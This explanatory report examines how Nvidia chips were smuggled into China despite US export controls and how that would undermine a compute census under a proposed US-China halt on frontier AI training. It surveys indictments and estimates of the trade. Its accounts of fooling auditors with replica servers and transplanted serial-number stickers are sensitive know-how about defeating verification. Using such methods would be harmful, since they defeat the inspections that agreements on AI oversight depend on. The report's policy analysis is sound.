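# How chip smuggling under export controls affects a later count of China's AI compute

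## Export controls, AI chips and the count a joint halt would need

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. Chinese buyers have still obtained some of them through shell companies, third countries and false paperwork. Some researchers have proposed that the United States and China stop training AI models above a set scale, because they fear that more capable systems would escape human control. Such a *joint halt* would have to start with a count of each side's chips. Chips smuggled into China could be missing from that count, and their holders could keep training models.

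Nobody has agreed to a joint halt. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the September 2026 US-China summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for a dialogue on AI in November, but no major breakthroughs. People outside government are working on how each country could check the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what such checking could and could not do.

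### AI chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100, which began shipping in 2022, became the standard of its generation. Huawei's Ascend 910C is a well-known Chinese counterpart. A single chip is of little use for training a large model, so operators put several in a server and connect many servers with fast cables into a cluster, where all the chips can work on one training run and exchange results.

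Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. The common unit is instead the H100-equivalent, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments from the research group Epoch AI, uses this unit. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips.

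Nvidia rates the H20, a slowed-down chip it made for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100. The ratio is about 0.15, so 100,000 H20s come to roughly 15,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H200, a later chip with the H100's peak speed and more memory, counts as one H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e.

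The measure is crude. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies it to Chinese holdings but warns that memory and software also affect what a chip can do. For example, the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it runs trained models better than the figure of 0.15 suggests. The sales figures behind the count are also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span a factor of about two, even for chips whose makers publish accounts.

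### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. The controls have changed direction several times, so whether a chip reached China lawfully depends on when it was exported.

- October 2022: BIS required licenses for sales to China of Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and H100, and in practice refused them. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, variants that stayed within the limits.
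- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits to cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which went on sale in February 2024, according to Epoch AI.
- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, which stopped the sales.
- July 2025: the administration reversed itself and said it would approve H20 sales after all.
- Summer 2025: China imposed limits of its own. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy it.
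- 13 January 2026: BIS opened the far more powerful H200 to case-by-case licensing.
- 19 November 2026: a new rule required licenses for chips in data centers, anywhere in the world, that supply significant compute to Chinese companies.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions the United States placed on H200 sales to China. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, and sellers must document who will use them. Some researchers thought the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. But Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing was approving foreign chips selectively, in some cases only for companies that also bought Chinese ones under a "70:30" ratio.

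Sales therefore started slowly. By July, more buyers had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first approved deliveries went to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in mid-November that it had no current plans for further shipments. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

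The November rule covers *remote access*, in which a Chinese customer uses chips in a data center outside China. This is not smuggling, because the chips never enter China. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule aims to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, data centers already serving Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of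 *diversion*, in which a chip goes to a buyer or a place other than the one on its papers.

A *smuggled chip* here is one that somebody physically brought into China in breach of these controls. The model alone does not show whether a chip was smuggled. An H800 that arrived in the summer of 2023 was bought lawfully, while an identical one shipped a year later without a license was contraband, and the two may now sit in the same rack. Anyone counting China's chips would find both kinds, along with Huawei's, which American export licenses never covered.

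### What a joint halt would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of an agreement for a joint halt. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for it is lacking. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits the number of operations instead.

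The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the coalition may monitor them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ceiling is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in the summer of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. The other three ceilings are higher, from 10^25 to 10^27. The ceiling matters for the count because the lower it is, the fewer chips are needed to break the agreement.

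Scher and colleagues would require supervision of any cluster larger than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. They reason that a violator with a cluster of the permitted size would have to wait a very long time. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. (The draft defines an H100e by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The two give the same ratio for most chips, including the H20.) The American remote-access rule starts at nearly 50 times as much compute.

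Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to locate every cluster above the limit in its territory, bring it into a declared site, and hand over a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each government would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centers would stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move into bigger, guarded facilities, and their owners would keep the chips and use them over the network.

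Inspectors then monitor the declared sites. Scher and colleagues list cameras, power and network traffic measurements, and re-running a sample of declared work to check that the results match. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Newly made chips are tracked from the factory onward.

The target of a full register after 120 days looks optimistic even by the draft's own schedule. An appendix brings clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100.

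*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Under this plan too, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In Gan's model, whose inputs are illustrative, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. A government that undercounts its rival's chips would therefore overestimate how long it has to respond to cheating.

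A halt would start with a *compute census*, a list of AI chips with their owners and locations. It draws on *declarations*, in which states or owners report what they hold. Under the Scher draft, each government answers for the chips in its own jurisdiction. If Malaysia joined, a cluster there that a Chinese company rents would therefore belong on Malaysia's register. A census of China alone would miss it, even if no one had broken a rule.

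### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration *correct* if what it states is true and *complete* if it leaves nothing out.

Suppose a Chinese company declares 4,000 H100s in one building. An inspector can test whether the declaration is correct by opening racks and comparing serial numbers with the list, which would reveal any missing chips. But if the company has another 2,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse in another province, checking the list won't reveal them, even if every item on it is correct. To test whether the declaration is complete, the inspector needs another source, such as a seller's invoices, a satellite picture, an electricity bill or an informant.

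Scher and colleagues divide the task in a similar way. A government first has to find the chips in its own country, including those owned by small firms and individuals. Other governments then have to make sure that it missed none and, which is harder, that it hid none. They think voluntary registration would not provide that assurance, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding chips.

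Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same difficulty from the engineering side. In their scheme, most existing chips come under control through declarations when a country joins, and detection has to find the rest. If new chips are tracked successfully, this search has to succeed only once, at the start. If the search fails, inspectors supervise only the compute that owners chose to declare.

*Undeclared compute* means chips that exist but are missing from the declaration, whether because a university forgot an old server room or because a ministry built a secret one. A *covert project* is forbidden AI development carried out in secret with undeclared compute. An incomplete census makes a covert project easier but does not prove that one exists.

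### The argument in five steps

The argument that smuggling would spoil a census depends on five claims. It fails if any of them is false, and a claim that is only partly true weakens the conclusion in proportion. The claims also depend on one another. For example, missing sales records would do little damage if owners came forward willingly.

1. Export controls give buyers reasons to conceal. A company that can order H100s openly has no use for a shell company in a third country. On the other side, a government that wanted a covert project would want secrecy under any trade policy, and it could hide chips that it had bought lawfully or made at home.

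2. Many chips entered China in this way. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s probably had by late 2025, a range wide enough to make the claim either modest or alarming. What counts is how large the smuggled stock is beside China's lawful and home-made chips, and beside the amount that a forbidden training run would take.

3. Smuggling cost the census the records it needs. An inspector would like to set the seller's books against the buyer's declaration, and a false buyer or destination breaks that link. Other traces may survive, among them the manufacturer's serial numbers and whatever the final owner kept.

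4. What the census misses could be large and hard to find. Here two things pull against each other. Chips scattered in small groups are easy to hide but awkward to train a large model on, while a big cluster is useful for training but needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

5. The owners would not declare their chips. They might fear American penalties, confiscation or the loss of a commercial advantage. They would, however, be answering to the Chinese government, which could order them to declare, offer them an amnesty, or prefer that they kept quiet.

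## How controlled chips have reached China: the documented cases

The claim that many chips entered China on false papers rests mainly on criminal cases. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have published dates, sums of money and sometimes chip counts. Most of what follows is alleged in indictments or criminal complaints, which are accusations. A smaller part is admitted in guilty pleas, each of which is an admission only by the person who enters it. EconoTimes, in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which included guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

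### The chain from maker to end user

Most AI chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Nvidia supplies chips to a server builder, which installs them in servers that a distributor may then sell to smaller customers. Each step produces paperwork: an order, an invoice, a shipping declaration and often a certificate in which the buyer states who will use the goods. Together, these documents record the end user, the destination, the contents of the box and the identity of the machine, usually its serial number.

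Diversion makes at least one of these false. It normally involves a *pass-through buyer* (a company that orders in its own name for somebody else) and a broker who connects that company with customers in China.

| Link | What it does | Record that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the chip and supplies server builders | End user, if a false customer gets into the maker's files |
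| Server builder | Installs chips in servers and sells them | End user: the sales file names a company that will not keep the servers |
| Distributor | Resells chips or servers, often to smaller customers | End user, and destination if the customer claims the goods will stay in the country |
| Pass-through buyer | Orders in its own name for somebody in China | End user and destination, in certificates, contracts and leases |
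| Broker | Finds the Chinese customers and arranges the onward journey | Destination, contents and sometimes identity, in shipping papers and on labels |
| End user in China | Runs the chips | Perhaps none: its own purchase records can be accurate |

Few cases have all six links. One company can play several parts, and in the largest case prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server builder of steering the pass-through buyer's orders. It also matters where the first false record enters. If a server builder wrongly believes that a firm in Malaysia is the end user, its invoice, service file and export declaration will all repeat the mistake without anyone else having to lie.

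### Supermicro: $2.5 billion of servers and a warehouse of replicas

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

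*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice's press release on the case, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, to place the orders. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Supermicro's staff had to approve each allocation, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared documents that presented Company-1 as the end user. Nobody involved had an export license.

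Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give an explicit figure for what reached China only for a few weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say it was at least about $510 million worth. For the rest, they argue in the indictment that most of the servers must have gone to China, since Company-1 could neither store nor use so many.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, treats between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases as diverted. It converts the full $2.5 billion, which is everything Company-1 bought, into about 80,000 chips, or roughly 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Half of those chips are Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100 with more than twice its speed. At the same average price, the $510 million in shipments that prosecutors dated and priced comes to about 16,000 chips, or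 29,000 H100e. The size of the biggest known case thus varies by a factor of five, depending on which of these two totals is counted.

Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Supermicro's compliance team audited a warehouse in August 2025 and, according to EconoTimes, recorded 2,107 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would have been nearly 17,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, the auditors counted dummies, and the real servers were already in China.

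Some of the same replicas were used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department sent its own inspectors. On 18 December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

This is the documented case of reused serial numbers. The Justice Department did not specify in its release whether the stickers came off the real servers or were copies. Either way, the serial numbers of working servers were on empty replicas in a Southeast Asian warehouse, while the servers themselves, which Supermicro had shipped under its own records, were allegedly in China. The other American prosecutions described here involve false labels, false customers and false descriptions of the goods, but no reused serial numbers.

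Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and adds that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors want it. A court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not settle how many servers reached China, and it does not bind the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang lives in Taiwan, out of the court's reach.

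Supermicro says the three deceived the company as well. It cut ties with all three, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the alleged conduct broke company policy. Its independent directors opened their own investigation in April 2026.

### Megaspeed: a gap of 50,000 chips

The other case of comparable size involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates AI data centers in Southeast Asia. No charges have been announced. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

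The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI, which quotes these figures, thinks most of the missing chips were B200s and estimates the gap at about 111,000 H100e. It also concludes that Megaspeed and Company-1 in the Supermicro case are probably different firms, because reporting names other suppliers for Megaspeed. The two cases therefore probably don't count the same servers twice.

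A gap like this doesn't prove diversion, because the chips may be in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody visited, or their owner may have lawfully resold them. The import total also runs up to November 2025, so chips that arrived after Nvidia's visits would look missing. Epoch AI's model therefore includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China. But in the Supermicro case, Epoch AI relied on the indictment to assume that at least half of the servers were diverted.

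Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said on 23 December 2025 that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, and it still stood by that statement in November 2026. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Nvidia as calling the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

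But the American government is still investigating. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report the sequence of events as officials described it. The Commerce and Justice Departments began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department later took over the investigation, which is now criminal.

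Since February 2025, Singapore has been running a separate inquiry into possible false declarations connected with server purchases. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025. It has since started an internal investigation and says its business is lawful, according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026).

Nvidia's assurance deserves less weight than an independent finding would, because the company had its own sales to defend. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also acknowledged in November 2026 that he had had an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. Still, both sides could be telling the truth about the inspections. Finding 86,000 chips where Megaspeed says they are confirms those chips but does not account for the other 50,000, for which Megaspeed could have lawful explanations that it has not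 made public.

### Smaller cases, some of them admitted

The best-established smuggling is much smaller in scale. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court papers described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to misstate both the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Sentencing was due on 18 February 2026.

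The $160 million includes attempts, and fewer chips are known to have arrived than it suggests. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea deal. At $25,000 each, the price implied by its figures for other H100 cases, those would be worth about $44 million.

The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in late 2025. Prosecutors allege that buyers obtained Nvidia chips by posing as customers in the United States or in countries where no license was necessary. At American warehouses, people working for Gong then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. By that point, the records would have been wrong about all four things they should establish. Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology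 company. He allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to mention China, and later discussed what false story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment.

In a case in Tampa, Florida, the supposed end user was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never taken part in a real-estate transaction and bought Nvidia chips for shipment to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. Two, between October 2024 and January 2025, allegedly delivered 400 A100s, the H100's predecessor, which Epoch AI counts as only 126 H100e. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which would have delivered ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. One of the four defendants owned an Alabama electronics company that supplied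 the chips, so in this case prosecutors accuse the distributor of knowing where they were going.

The most recent American case involves the earliest alleged shipments. At the beginning of October 2026, the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called Earthmade Computer. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reports the government's claim that he bought equipment and sent it to China without licenses in 2023 and 2024. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* puts the value of the servers, which contained Nvidia components, at more than $300 million, nearly twice the Hao Global sum. The shipments allegedly traveled through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026). The case has not yet gone to trial.

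If the allegations against Lui are true, the government took at least two years to make them public. Epoch AI compiled its list of known diversions in April 2026, before the allegations were public, so it does not include him. The list attributes about 10,000 chips to a firm called Aperia, about 5,600 to one individual and 1,600 to a company called ALX Solutions. The smallest entries are a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 chips and a college student with six. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about nine-tenths of the compute on the list, so most of the total depends on one unproven indictment and one unexplained gap.

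On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers built around the B300, a newer chip than the B200. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, reports that Nvidia staff were among those indicted. If so, this is another case, after Supermicro, in which prosecutors accuse a supplier's own staff. At eight chips each, 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100e if a B300 is about as fast as a B200. That is much less than in the Supermicro case, but more than 90 times the 16 H100e limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

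The public cases are an unrepresentative sample of the trade, because they depend on who talked, which shipments customs officers opened and how hard the government pursued smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source who said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI instead. If that is right, some of the smuggling the government suspected never became a public case.

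### Why the sellers' checks failed

American suppliers check their customers, and the checks sometimes work. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Chips in 600 of the servers needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million in advance. Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that he and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, intended the servers for China from the start.

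During a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The following month the chip's manufacturer could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the order was never completed. In April 2024 English allegedly asked the same seller for 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company, but that order also failed. The government charged the three men in March 2026, and the charges remain unproven.

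These orders, worth $170 million, should not be included in any count of smuggled chips, because none of the servers reached China. The check worked because it took place before delivery and tested whether the customer was real. But the refusal was a small setback for the buyers, who just had to find another company name. Prosecutors can describe this case because the check succeeded. If a false customer had passed the same review, the sale would look like any other in the seller's books.

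Supermicro's compliance team also had suspicions, and as Company-1's orders grew, it put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

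Prosecutors say Supermicro's checks failed because people who profited from the sales had influence over the checks. The company's compliance staff depended on colleagues for access to the customer, and those colleagues were allegedly working with the customer. Jay Clayton, the US attorney whose office brought the case, said the purpose of the alleged scheme was to drive sales and generate revenue. An outside auditor with no stake in the sale would have been harder to influence, but would still have needed the buyer to grant access.

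The auditors also relied on a check that could not distinguish servers from replicas. They compared labels in a warehouse with a list, and a replica can carry the right label. Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed the replicas, because they did not work. The auditors should also have asked why Company-1 had spent billions of dollars on some of the most sought-after hardware in the world and was apparently keeping it in storage.

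The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 had the same weakness. Sun and his associate evidently knew that the inspectors were coming, because they had prepared the warehouse the day before. It is not clear from the charges whether the inspectors believed what they saw. By the time prosecutors indicted the three defendants three months later, they had the surveillance footage. The government's evidence came more from that footage and the defendants' messages to each other than from the inspection.

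Some checks were meant to ensure that equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI quotes reporting on a broker, "William", who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff for this purpose. Epoch AI still counts 2,400 chips under William's name as diverted and resold. Staff checking an installation have no particular reason to ask who owns the cluster or whether it will still be there in a month.

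That last difficulty affects every visit after delivery, because a visit shows only where a server is that day, and the server can be moved. For a time, officials also had little legal reason to check shipments before delivery. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with papers for Malaysia or Singapore that appeared valid, because exports to those countries needed no license. Under the November 2026 rule, those exports now need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

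In October 2026, American officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's customer checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nvidia responded on 30 November by announcing that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where a chip is and confirms that it is genuine (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. The company will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

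An empty case and a sticker would be much less likely to pass a check by software running inside the server. But Nvidia's requirement covers only cloud companies outside China, and it comes too late for the servers in these cases. It will not reveal the location of chips that are already in China.

### Whom the smugglers were deceiving

In nearly all of these cases, the alleged lies were told to American companies or officials. The Supermicro defendants used encrypted messages to discuss how to hide the scheme from the manufacturer's compliance team and the US authorities. English gave his certificates to a California seller. Hsu's false papers concerned exports from the United States, and Yuan's cover story was meant for the officials who had detained the goods. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed also concerns what somebody may have declared when buying servers, although the law that may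 have been broken is Singapore's.

The trade seems to have been less secretive inside China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, and that resellers have to be somewhat visible to find customers. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found dozens of them in 2024. In both the Janford and Hao Global cases, money for the chips came by wire from China. In its announcements, the Justice Department does not allege that anyone lied to the Chinese government about what was arriving.

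That is weak evidence about what Beijing knows, because American prosecutors have no reason to charge anyone with misleading Chinese officials, and they see little of what happens to a server after it crosses the border. After Beijing turned against the H20 in the summer of 2025, companies that kept importing American chips may also have had reason to be discreet within China.

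## How many chips were smuggled: three estimates and their methods

Three groups have published estimates of the whole trade, including the part that never became a public case, and all of them used Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, an analyst gives each uncertain input, such as the number of dealers, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value for each input at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result is the central estimate, and the range that holds the middle 90% of results shows the uncertainty. The reliability of that range depends on how good the analyst's guesses about the inputs are.

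### The forecasts of 2023

Before the trade grew, analysts had almost no data. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. They saw two ways to smuggle more. Many shell companies could each place small orders with distributors, or a few working cloud companies could buy in bulk and send most of the chips on to China. Grunewald and Aird expected about 5,500 chips in 2025 if smugglers made a serious attempt, with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

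Later the same month, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a similar estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections between chips. Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before that month. His industry sources said that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

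### CNAS: sellers multiplied by sales, for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS paper, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, the same two researchers had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their later median was about eleven times their earlier one.

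Grunewald and Fist get most of their estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising controlled chips online, and its reporters reached 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They thought the true number could be half or double that, because some sellers have no real chips or run several storefronts, while the biggest may not advertise at all. They used a 90% range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

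The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, or 117,000 chips a year. If each seller sold 17 chips a month, the total would be about 15,000, and at 1,000 a month it would be 900,000. Sales per seller therefore account for most of the uncertainty. The figure of 17 a month is not extreme, because it matches the average of about 200 a year that Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports. They chose a higher figure because journalists had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, although they conceded that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

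Grunewald and Fist separately modeled cloud companies acting as fronts. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give roughly 65,000 chips. For 2024, they assigned a 20% chance to this happening alongside the smaller trade, a 75% chance to the smaller trade alone, and a 5% chance to their whole framework being wrong.

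The 20% weight now looks low, because the two largest alleged cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both involve bulk orders by companies that claimed to need the servers for data centers. A higher weight would raise the 2024 figure. Grunewald and Fist also named a bias that would make their estimate too high. They concentrated on the ways smuggling could succeed, so they expected to have underestimated the difficulties.

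As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual-chip listings. Applying these averages to all the listings gives nearly 100,000 chips for sale in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake. The data is better evidence that the market was large than it is for any particular number.

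### ChinaTalk: adding 2025

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count of China's compute used the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. ChinaTalk expected more smuggling in 2025 because the faster B200 had become available and Chinese companies could no longer buy the H20 after April. The simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the 2024 figure gives a total of 452,000 H100e.

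The median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026. ChinaTalk's analyst then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which lifted the median by 30%. The increase came from learning about chips that had already reached China. ChinaTalk acknowledged that every new data point could "wildly alter the estimate". Such news also tends to push the estimate up, because prosecutors have little reason to announce that a suspected shipment never took place.

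ChinaTalk made two simplifications when it added the years together. First, it counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100, so their 2024 median is only 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. Second, it added the two years' lower ends to get the bottom of its overall range, about 194,000, and their upper ends to get the top, 1.35 million. That would be right only if the errors for both years always went in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would often offset each other and the range would be narrower.

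### The Financial Times and its billion-dollar quarter

Apart from court cases, the main evidence for 2025 is a *Financial Times* investigation published that July. It reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened export controls in April. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the trade. The B200 was the most sought-after product.

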